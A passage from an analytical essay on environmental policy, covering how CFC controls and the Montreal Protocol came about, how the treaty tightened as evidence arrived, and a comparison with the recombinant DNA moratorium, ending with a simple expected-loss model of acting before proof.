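It was reasonable to distrust the measurements in 1987, since it took a large international review to get a reliable trend out of them. But the models that governments had relied on underestimated the danger, because they failed to predict the Antarctic ozone hole at all and predicted too little loss elsewhere. Benedick writes that chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without any visible effect on ozone, and that the ozone then collapsed. None of the forecasts that negotiators saw in Montreal included such a threshold.

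## Why did governments and chemical companies accept the controls?

Before governments met in Montreal, several had already banned CFCs in spray cans, which people could easily do without. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that spray cans had become the most important use of CFCs and the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s.

### The spray-can bans

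American shoppers acted before their government did, cutting their demand for aerosols by more than half soon after Molina and Rowland's warning. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced that it would phase out CFC propellants. Other companies followed, according to *There's Money in the Air*, a study of the chemical company DuPont (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York State made companies label them.

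Federal officials did not require proof of damage either. Morris quotes Alexander Schmidt, head of the Food and Drug Administration, who called the issue "a simple case of negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and so endanger health.

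The American rule on spray cans, published on 17 March 1978, banned CFC propellants in non-essential products and set criteria for exempting essential ones. Albritton dates the ban to 1974 and Morris to 1976, perhaps because sales collapsed well before the law changed. Canada and a few Nordic countries also banned certain uses within a few years.

The change made little difference to consumers, since companies could use chlorine-free propellants in spray cans. Sunstein adds that skin cancer was easy to picture and that hairspray was not a necessity. He reports that American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 per cent after the ban. That figure must cover only aerosols with CFCs, because companies went on selling aerosols without them.

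But the bans covered only one use of CFCs and did not limit the total. Manufacturers sold more and more CFCs for refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam, and by the mid-1980s this growth had more than offset the earlier decline.

The American ban also moved much of the industry to Europe, where governments had refused to follow. Maxwell and Briscoe give an estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market as a result. These companies were left with more factories than they needed, and for more than a decade they could not raise their prices in real terms. CFCs became a much less attractive business in the United States than in Europe, which affected how American and European companies later saw a treaty.

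### The United States against the European Community

In 1980 the EPA proposed to control uses of CFCs other than aerosols, and eventually to ban them. The Reagan administration, which took office the next year, was unsympathetic, and falling forecasts of ozone loss made it easier to do nothing. According to an article in the Cato Institute's archive, the chemical industry argued that governments should wait until somebody had measured a significant loss of ozone. In 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known then what they had since learned.

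The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to act, and the settlement required the agency to decide by 1986 whether to control American production of CFCs. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that this pushed the administration towards a treaty, because otherwise only American companies would have lost the use of CFCs. NRDC is describing its own victory, but Maxwell and Briscoe also report that by 1986 a DuPont manager and the head of the industry's lobby group thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted first.

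In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC spray cans. A wider ban would have cost Americans almost nothing, since they already had one, but it would have cost Britain a good deal. CFC exports were important to Britain's foreign earnings, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering".

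The twelve-nation European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, was the main opponent of controls. Benedick, who led the American negotiators, says it relied heavily on self-serving data from a few companies, including ICI, Atochem of France and Hoechst of Germany. Company executives often sat on official delegations. Benedick also says that during the talks the Americans came across an official EC instruction written on Atochem's letterhead. He was not a neutral observer, but this claim is about a specific document. The Europeans, in turn, suspected the Americans of commercial motives and thought American producers had secretly developed substitutes.

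The talks became serious in December 1986. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent, and Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway also supported strict controls. The EC, led by France, Italy and Britain, wanted a freeze. The Protocol's 50 per cent cut was roughly a compromise between the two.

The EC changed its position partly because of its procedures. According to a note in Haas (1992), *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, a small committee made up of the past, present and next chairs of the environment ministers' meeting first drafted the EC's positions. The chair changed every six months, and once Britain had rotated off this committee, the remaining members could support stricter controls. Britain could still block them in the full committee, which worked by consensus. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, says that the other members simply outmanoeuvred Britain.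 He also credits the election of Greens to the West German parliament in 1983. That election cannot explain by itself why the EC gave way in 1987, four years later, but it may help to explain why West Germany was among the countries pushing for stricter controls.

Developing countries also complained that rich countries had caused the problem. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone loss was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution". India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs. In response, governments included the treaty's ten-year delay for developing countries, and later added money to help them switch away from CFCs.

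### The argument inside the Reagan administration

In early 1987 American officials still disagreed about their own proposal. Some accepted a freeze but no cuts. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the cost of federal policies, opposed strict controls, while the EPA wanted them. The Senate sided with the EPA, voting 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50 per cent and the eventual elimination of nearly all use.

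Documents from May 1987 show officials arguing in terms of costs and benefits. In draft testimony for a Senate hearing, Claussen (1987), an EPA official, presented what she called a preliminary analysis of both. Two days after the hearing, Moore (1987), writing for the president's Council of Economic Advisers in *Ozone Background Paper*, asked for a paragraph on costs and benefits in the White House's briefing. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a set of discussion points dated 20 May, says the ultimate aim is a policy "in which the benefits outweigh the costs" and describes the costs of inaction as "potentially enormous".

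The paragraph that Moore suggested, published by the National Security Archive, estimates that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. Cutting a further 30 per cent would prevent another 78,700, a benefit worth $106 billion. That is about $1.35 million per life. At the same rate, the freeze and 20 per cent cut would be worth about $1.3 trillion.

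Moore called his estimate a lower bound because it left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all damage other than to health. But it also assumed that the models' forecasts of ozone loss were right and that people would not change their behaviour, for example by staying out of the sun. His figures attribute over 90 per cent of the lives saved to the freeze and the first cut, so an official who wanted to stop there could have quoted them too, although $106 billion was still far more than anyone expected the extra cut to cost.

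### The EPA's estimate and its assumptions

The EPA's own figures were larger. Sunstein takes them from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. They give the ozone loss the EPA expected, and the benefits and costs to the United States alone in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
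| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7 per cent | 10.4 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50 per cent | 49 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

Most of the benefit came from health. Without controls, the EPA expected more than 5 million skin cancer deaths and 25 million cataracts in the United States by 2165. With a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, it expected 200,000 deaths and 2 million cataracts.

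These figures depend on strong assumptions. A 50 per cent loss of ozone by 2100 requires emissions to keep growing for decades, because frozen emissions would have caused only a small loss. The analysis also covers nearly two centuries of harm. Economists normally discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive, but the EPA chose a low discount rate, so deaths in the distant future still counted for a lot.

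A different estimate, which Sunstein adapts from a 1997 Canadian study, covers the whole world but stops in 2060. It puts the number of deaths avoided at 333,500, less than a tenth of the EPA's figure for the United States alone. The benefits come to about $1.1 trillion and the costs to $235 billion, a ratio of about five to one, compared with about 170 to one in the EPA's estimate. The controls still look worthwhile on these figures, and the EPA's conclusion would hold even if it had overstated the treaty's benefits a hundredfold.

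It is harder to say how much the EPA's numbers influenced the decision. The agency's final *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) is dated 1 August 1988, almost eleven months after the signing, so the negotiators in Montreal had only earlier versions.

### DuPont from 1974 to 1986

DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In June 1975 it said in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the advertisement alongside the company's dismissals of the theory, such as its 1979 claim that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion.

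The promise was conditional, and DuPont kept the right to decide when the condition was met. In the meantime, it warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. It also helped pay for a university research programme and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results.

DuPont also looked for substitutes for CFCs. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that the company identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. But it then stopped funding the research. Its scientists had found that the possible substitutes were either too toxic or too expensive, and no customer would pay more while CFCs were still on sale. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete".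 Regulation was the only likely reason for anyone to buy them, and the threat of it receded in the early 1980s.

In June 1986 two DuPont employees, the chemical physicist Joe Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland, reviewed the science again. They used models like those in the recent international assessment and found that growing production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every set of assumptions. They recommended holding production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont announced that it would support an international limit. The company waited until the industry's lobby group, which included DuPont's customers, had made a similar announcement.

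The companies also conceded that they could develop substitutes within about five years, which removed one of their best arguments, that refrigeration depended on CFCs. The substitutes were not ready, however. DuPont had made limited progress, so the Europeans were probably wrong to believe it had made a secret breakthrough.

DuPont's managers saw commercial advantages in the controls. They expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Making them took difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, which would keep small competitors out. Customers could afford the increase because the gas was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But nobody would pay these prices unless governments limited CFCs everywhere.

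DuPont's patents on CFCs had run out in the 1940s, according to Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*. Some observers are therefore wrong to suggest that the company wanted a ban because its patents were expiring. Smith also rules out a change of management as the reason for the company's changes of strategy.

### DuPont's refusal and its reversal in 1988

DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol but did not agree that the science required cuts. It preferred the treaty partly because it feared that American rules would be stricter. It thought limiting the growth of CFCs was enough, and it wanted 20 to 30 years to switch to substitutes, while the EPA wanted ten. DuPont's Heckert refused to go further, writing in a letter to the Senate, quoted in Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission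 reductions".

The Ozone Trends Panel reported in March 1988 that ozone had already decreased over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed immediately recommended that DuPont cut production, and senior managers accepted their advice in less than a week. On 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont presented this as a purely scientific decision. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects "one time that week". That may be true, but DuPont's managers had studied them two years earlier. They also knew the panel's findings would lead to faster cuts, and one vice-president wanted DuPont to announce first to get most of the credit. A manager at ICI was unimpressed and said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

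The science still seems to have made a real difference to the timing of DuPont's decision. The commercial case for substitutes was much the same in February 1988 as in March, when the panel reported, yet DuPont defended a slower transition until then. The company eventually kept its 1975 promise, but only when the evidence was very strong and it had another product to sell.

The plan did not work out entirely as DuPont hoped. FTC staff noted that the EPA's 1988 rule gave all the permits for making CFCs to existing American producers, which protected them from new competitors while supplies shrank. But in 1990 Congress taxed some of the resulting extra profit. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that still contained some chlorine and that DuPont had counted on selling for years. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, so they didn't need a substitute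 from DuPont.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

Haas thinks a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials was mainly responsible for the controls. He calls it an epistemic community, meaning experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what to do about it. He bases his account on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Kenya, where the United Nations Environment Programme has its headquarters. He says the network persuaded individuals and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. In his view, its most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, which then changed the situation for everyone else.

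The events of 1986 support him. The international assessment appeared, DuPont's scientists reached similar conclusions, and the company changed its position in September. In November the State Department set out principles for a treaty. But European governments had access to the same science and still wanted only a freeze. Expert advice therefore explains why some people in Washington pushed so hard for controls, but not why Britain and France resisted for so long.

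Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on commercial advantage, together with the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Profit alone does not explain the timing, because DuPont knew about HFC-134a in 1976 and spent the early 1980s opposing the rules that would have created a market for it. By 1986 it expected regulation anyway, and it could choose between rules for American companies only and rules that also covered its foreign competitors. The prospect of profit explains well why DuPont accepted controls it thought were coming, but not why they were coming or why governments agreed to cut CFCs by half when the company had asked only for a limit.

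Public pressure may have been weaker than people now remember. Dialogue Earth reports that in an American poll around the start of 1988, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern, even though the ozone hole had been in the news for two years. Public alarm had more effect in the 1970s, when it drove spray cans off store shelves.

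Sunstein argues that national self-interest is the best explanation. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. Drawing on Barrett's figures, he concludes that the treaty did not solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by leaving the effort to others, even though all would be better off if all made it. The United States still wanted a treaty because, according to the EPA's forecasts for 2100, acting alone would only have postponed the damage.

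Grundmann replies that cost-benefit analysis was not why the United States sought an ambitious treaty. He credits a coalition of scientists, agencies and diplomats who prevailed despite White House resistance. The dates support his account of the policy's origins. The United States had banned CFC spray cans nine years before the White House debate, and it announced its principles for a treaty six months before Moore's memorandum. But Grundmann relies on Benedick's book about the negotiations, in which Benedick calls the Council of Economic Advisers' study a "major break" in the internal dispute. So the analysis probably saved a policy that other people had started.

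Self-interest explains Europe's position less well. Sunstein suggests that the Europeans may have misunderstood their costs and benefits. That is plausible, since Europeans also get skin cancer, but it weakens his theory, because almost any position would fit if a country's interest is whatever its government believes it to be at the time.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler raise the possibility that many countries would have cut CFCs without a treaty. They found that, before the Protocol took effect, many had reduced their emissions by more than it required. But the Protocol took effect in January 1989, more than a year after countries signed it and more than two years after DuPont told its customers to expect a limit. Sunstein accepts that countries had their own reasons to cut, but doubts that all these reductions would have happened without the prospect of binding obligations.

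Emissions in the years before the negotiations support his doubt. From about 1983 to 1986 governments could cut CFCs voluntarily, but emissions grew. Companies changed their plans when they expected controls. An environmental manager at a large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that the firm had not waited for DuPont's substitutes because "the writing was on the wall."

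## How did the Montreal Protocol change as the evidence came in?

The 1987 treaty covered eight chemicals and included no plan to eliminate any of them. The negotiators expected to revise it and wrote a procedure for doing so into the text.

### What governments agreed in 1987

The Protocol's first annex lists five CFCs and three halons. It weights each chemical by how much ozone a given amount destroys, compared with the same amount of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. CFC-113, used as a solvent, has a weighting of 0.8, and halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, has a weighting of 10. A country multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its weighting and adds up the results separately for CFCs and halons. A country's consumption is its production plus imports, minus exports.

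Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its weighted total was 140 tonnes, so it could use no more than 112 weighted tonnes a year after the 20 per cent cut and 70 after the 50 per cent cut. The treaty let the country choose which CFC to cut first, so it could start with the uses that were cheapest to replace.

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* starts the freeze on CFCs in the seventh month after the treaty took effect, which was July 1989. Halons had fewer substitutes and got more time. In the British government's edition of the original text, FCDO (1990), their freeze begins in the thirty-seventh month, January 1992, and no cut follows. A two-thirds majority of the parties could cancel the 50 per cent cut in CFCs if they accounted for two-thirds of the parties' consumption.

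The treaty could enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven countries or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. These conditions protected the first countries to join from having to make cuts while most of the market carried on unchanged, but a few large consumers could have delayed the treaty by staying out.

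Governments also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out of the treaty. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the eight chemicals from non-members. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-members. These bans prevented a company from escaping the controls by moving its factory to a country outside the treaty and selling the output back to members. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it was following the treaty's rules.

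Developing countries could wait ten years before making the cuts, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. Under this limit, India and China, with about 1.9 billion people between them, could have used well over 500,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986. The delay might therefore have cancelled much of the reduction in rich countries. India and China had not signed the treaty, which offered them no definite sum for joining.

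### How the treaty could be revised

The treaty required the parties to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, whichever way the evidence pointed. A year before each review, they had to convene expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics.

The parties could change the size or timing of a cut in a chemical already on the list by making an "adjustment". They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, as long as it represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The adjustment bound every party, including those that had voted against it, about six months after formal notification, and no parliament had to ratify it.

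Adding a chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. Amendments also took much longer than adjustments to take effect. According to the dates in the United Nations handbook, the amendment that governments agreed in London in June 1990 took more than two years to enter into force, while the adjustments they agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect for everyone after ten months.

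### London and Copenhagen

By the time the parties met in London, scientists had confirmed that CFCs were destroying ozone, and DuPont had promised to stop making them. Because halving emissions would still have let chlorine build up, the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. They later moved the phase-out date forward in Copenhagen.

| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
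|---|---|---|---|
| The five original CFCs | 50 per cent cut from July 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| The three halons | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride, used to make CFCs and as a solvent | None | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | None | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |
| HCFCs, substitutes for CFCs | None | Reporting only | End by 2030 |
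| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | None | None | Freeze from 1995 |

These dates applied to industrial countries, and the treaty allowed exceptions for uses the parties judged essential. Developing countries kept their ten-year delay, so most had until 2010 to give up CFCs.

The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, which the parties agreed to raise to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had made financial help a condition, but it was probably not their only reason for joining, since the trade restrictions would have hurt them more as other countries joined if they had stayed out.

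The fund still operates. Three United Nations agencies, the World Bank and individual donor countries carry out its projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

### Which steps were still precaution?

Governments adopted the Protocol as a precaution in September 1987, but its first binding limit took effect in July 1989, more than a year after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported. The treaty therefore required no country to cut CFCs before there was good evidence of damage. Companies did start looking for substitutes earlier, because they expected the limits. The main benefit of acting before proof was that governments already had a treaty, a list of chemicals and a voting procedure when the proof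 came.

The London and Copenhagen decisions on CFCs and halons followed the evidence, though governments still had to judge how quickly industry could manage without the chemicals.

Methyl bromide is a better example of precaution. Farmers used it to fumigate soil, but the sea also releases it. In 1992 scientists knew that bromine destroys ozone, but they were unsure how much of the methyl bromide in the air came from human activity or how fast natural processes removed it, so they did not know how much difference controls on farmers would make. Governments first agreed to a freeze, and only later agreed to end most uses.

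HCFCs fall in between. They contain chlorine, whose effect on ozone was no longer in serious doubt, but most of an HCFC breaks down before reaching the stratosphere. Governments could apply what they had learned from CFCs without first detecting ozone loss caused by HCFCs in particular.

The treaty's largest later extension mainly addressed global warming rather than ozone loss. Companies had replaced many of the banned chemicals with HFCs, which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them. *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports an estimate that this amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Scientists had long known that HFCs trap heat, so governments were responding to established evidence about a problem that the treaty had made worse.

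### Has the ozone layer recovered?

The ozone layer has started to recover. The Ozone Secretariat's head said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure covers production and use. Levels in the atmosphere are falling much more slowly, because the chemicals last for decades and still leak from old insulation and landfills. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) quotes Stephen Montzka of NOAA as saying that, since 2000, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere had fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole.

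The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with an average area of 18.7 million square kilometres in the peak season. WMO (2026) also measures the hole by how much ozone is missing, and puts the 2025 maximum at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010.

In 2026 the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres, the seventh largest in 48 years of observations, according to Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026). An unusually strong ring of winds had kept the air over Antarctica cold and isolated. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) reports that the hole was shallower than other large ones. According to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team,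 estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if the chemicals had been at their 2000 level.

With so much variation, a run of small holes could be luck. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) ran climate models many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how much Antarctic ozone varies by chance. They also worked out what pattern of change, by height and by month, a decline in ozone-depleting chemicals should produce, and looked for it in satellite measurements from 2005 onwards. By 2018 the pattern was clear enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the recovery was mainly due to the decline in the chemicals. This is much stronger evidence than the size of the hole in any year, because warmer weather or a change in the winds would be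 unlikely to produce the same pattern. The result relies on the models getting natural variation about right.

Scientists usually define recovery as a return to 1980 ozone levels. The 2022 international assessment, summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projected recovery by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world, if governments keep their current policies. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

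The Antarctic ozone layer may recover later than expected. In 2025 NASA and NOAA projected recovery in the late 2060s, and in 2026 they projected it in the 2070s, though a report on European satellite data in Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026) still gives the 2060s. One likely reason for a delay is that the treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, which are raw materials for other chemicals. Governments allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that these emissions are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks and debris from spacecraft together could delay it by up to ten years.

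### The world without the treaty

Researchers estimate what the controls achieved by modelling the atmosphere without them. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, assumed that production would have grown by 3 per cent a year. In their model, the world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasted all year and a similar one formed over the Arctic. In the 2050s, ozone collapsed in the lower stratosphere over the tropics, where the air had become cold enough for the kind of reactions on particles that destroy ozone over Antarctica. By about 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

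These losses are far greater than those the EPA forecast in the 1980s, and they depend heavily on the assumption that production keeps growing. At 3 per cent growth a year, production in 2065 would be around ten times that of 1987. The atmospheric scientist Laura Revell similarly says in UNIAN's *Озоновий шар відновлюється* (2025) that emissions at the rates of the 1970s and 1980s would have almost destroyed the ozone layer by the middle of this century.

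Governments would probably have acted at some point in those eighty years as the hole spread and skin cancer increased. The model is good evidence that CFCs could have caused a catastrophe, but it overstates what the 1987 treaty prevented, because the realistic alternative was a later treaty. The same caution applies to UN Secretary-General António Guterres's claim that the Protocol has avoided up to 1°C of warming by protecting carbon-storing plants from ultraviolet radiation.

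### Illegal CFC-11

Countries report their own production under the treaty, and by 2010 they were reporting almost no new CFC-11. In 2018 atmospheric measurements showed that somebody was still making it. Scientists know roughly how long CFC-11 lasts in the air, so they can work out emissions by comparing how fast its concentration falls with how fast it would fall if nobody released more. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012 and that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. Leaks from old equipment could not easily explain a sudden increase, and the measurements pointed to eastern Asia as the source.

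The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then questioned Chinese makers of insulating foam, and companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. China's government inspected factories and closed illegal ones, and global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

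The cheating did not undo the recovery, and the treaty's parties corrected it fairly quickly once they knew. But it had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and researchers could locate the source partly because good monitoring stations happened to be downwind. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed adding stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on the arrangements. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, because atmospheric measurements still do not match what countries report.

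### Did the treaty come too late?

The Protocol did not prevent the ozone hole, though it is often cited as an example of early action. *A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario* (Ha-Duong, Mégie and Hauglustaine, 2003) argues that governments could have prevented it at moderate cost by acting earlier.

Their argument about the chemistry is plausible, although there was little time to act. The NASA record shows the hole deepening quickly from the early 1980s. CFCs take about ten years to start destroying ozone, so governments would have had to make deep cuts worldwide within a few years of Molina and Rowland's warning.

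The claim about cost is convincing for spray cans, since European companies could have replaced the propellants as easily as American ones did. It is less convincing for refrigeration, which did not yet have a safe, affordable substitute. But a ban might have made companies develop one sooner, as the prospect of a treaty did ten years later.

To prevent the ozone hole, governments in the 1970s would have had to act on forecasts of gradual ozone loss decades away, without knowing that a hole would form. If they had acted and the hole had never appeared, people might now cite the CFC controls as an expensive overreaction.

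## Which conditions let precaution come before proof?

Biologists halted some of their experiments because of a risk nobody had tested, about three years after they first discussed it. Governments took thirteen years to act on CFCs, although chemists had repeatedly tested the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. So the strength of the evidence does not by itself explain when people accept a restriction.

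| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | CFCs, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism of harm | Gut bacteria might spread dangerous new DNA; untested | Chlorine destroys ozone; well tested |
| Named acts to stop | Two kinds of experiment in 1974, six in 1976 | Making and using eight chemicals |
| Remedy already known | Yes for a halt; weakened hosts were new | Yes for spray cans; not yet for refrigeration |
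| Few actors | A small field whose members knew each other | A few large producers, but many users |
| Choke point | Research grants, mainly from 1976 | Factories, and trade with non-members |
| Bearable cost | Delays to research with no products yet | About $21 billion for the United States, by the EPA's estimate |
| Respected insiders in favour | Berg and others who wanted to use the method | Atmospheric scientists; DuPont, for a limit only |
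| Threat of worse regulation | Little in July 1974; lawyers raised it in 1975 | Stricter rules for American companies alone |
| Built-in review | A meeting within months, then interim rules | Reviews in 1990 and at least every four years |
| What happened to the rules | Loosened from 1978 | Tightened from 1990 |

The cases differ most in the strength of the evidence and the burden of the restrictions. Unsurprisingly, people accepted the lighter restriction, a delay to research, on weaker evidence.

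The NIH later loosened its guidelines when tests found little danger, and governments tightened the treaty when measurements confirmed the damage. The NIH could also have prohibited more experiments, and the treaty's parties could have voted to cancel the 50 per cent cut. That flexibility counts in favour of both systems, but in each case the evidence happened to support the change that the people under the rules wanted. Biologists wanted fewer restrictions. By 1990 the big CFC producers had substitutes to sell, and Sunstein reports that even ICI, which had resisted controls, now saw commercial opportunities in them. Methyl bromide was a harder test because American farmers wanted to keep using it, and they won exemptions that delayed its phase-out by years.

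### What is acting early worth?

Restricting an activity can make sense even if the hazard is probably not real. In a hypothetical example, a restriction causes losses of 10 per period and lasts for up to ten periods. If the hazard is real, one period without the restriction causes losses of 200. After one period everyone learns whether the hazard is real, and if it is, they restrict the activity for the remaining nine periods.

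Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. People who wait can expect to lose 200p in the first period and 90p from the later restriction, or 290p in total. People who act at once lose 10 in the first period. They lose another 90 if the hazard is real; otherwise they lift the restriction and lose nothing more. Their expected loss is therefore 10 + 90p, which is less than 290p whenever p is above 5 per cent.

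If nobody can lift the restriction once it is in place, acting at once costs 100 whatever the truth turns out to be. This is less than 290p only if p is above about 34 per cent. Being able to lift the restriction therefore makes it worth acting on a hazard about one-seventh as likely.

The threshold also depends on how many actors comply. If only a quarter do, the restriction prevents a quarter of the harm in the first period, or 50p. If it still costs 10, the threshold rises from 5 to 20 per cent. The cost might also fall when fewer actors comply, and if it fell to a quarter, the threshold would return to 5 per cent. But those who comply can lose business to those who don't, as American CFC makers did after the spray-can ban. And if one laboratory alone could cause the whole disaster, restraint by a quarter of laboratories would prevent much less than a quarter of the harm.

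The thresholds also depend heavily on how bad the harm would be:

| Restriction | Threshold if one unrestricted period costs 200 | Threshold if it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Can be lifted; everyone complies | 5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Cannot be lifted; everyone complies | About 34 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| Can be lifted; a quarter comply | 20 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

A restriction may be impossible to lift in practice even if the law allows it. If it stops the research that would show whether the risk is real, nobody ever has grounds to remove it, and the higher threshold applies. The biologists mostly avoided this problem because they let a lot of work continue and could test *E. coli* K-12 under containment.

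The example understates the case for acting early on CFCs, because it assumes the harm ends once the restriction begins. Sunstein notes that the countries seeking strict controls in 1987 emphasised how long the chemicals last, and argued that delay would make "even more costly measures" necessary later.

One objection is that nobody has these numbers when they need them. In 1974, for example, no biologist could have given the probability of an epidemic. A threshold requires less, because people only have to judge whether the probability is above or below it. But anyone who is free to imagine a large enough harm can push the threshold as close to zero as they like, and here the objection to acting on a mere possibility is strongest. The best protection is to require a specific account of how the harm would happen before using a very large estimate of it in the calculation.

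### Why two successes are not enough

People remember Asilomar and Montreal because somebody acted, which creates a selection bias. The features the two cases share may be just as common among warnings that led to no action. Other cases can show that a condition is not necessary, because people accepted a restriction without it, or not sufficient, because they did nothing even when it was present.

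In the ozone dispute, a stated mechanism, a short list of chemicals and a small number of producers were not enough to bring agreement. All three conditions were present from 1974, yet in March 1985 governments could not agree on any limit. They agreed only after the science, the publicity and DuPont's interests had all changed.

### Climate treaties

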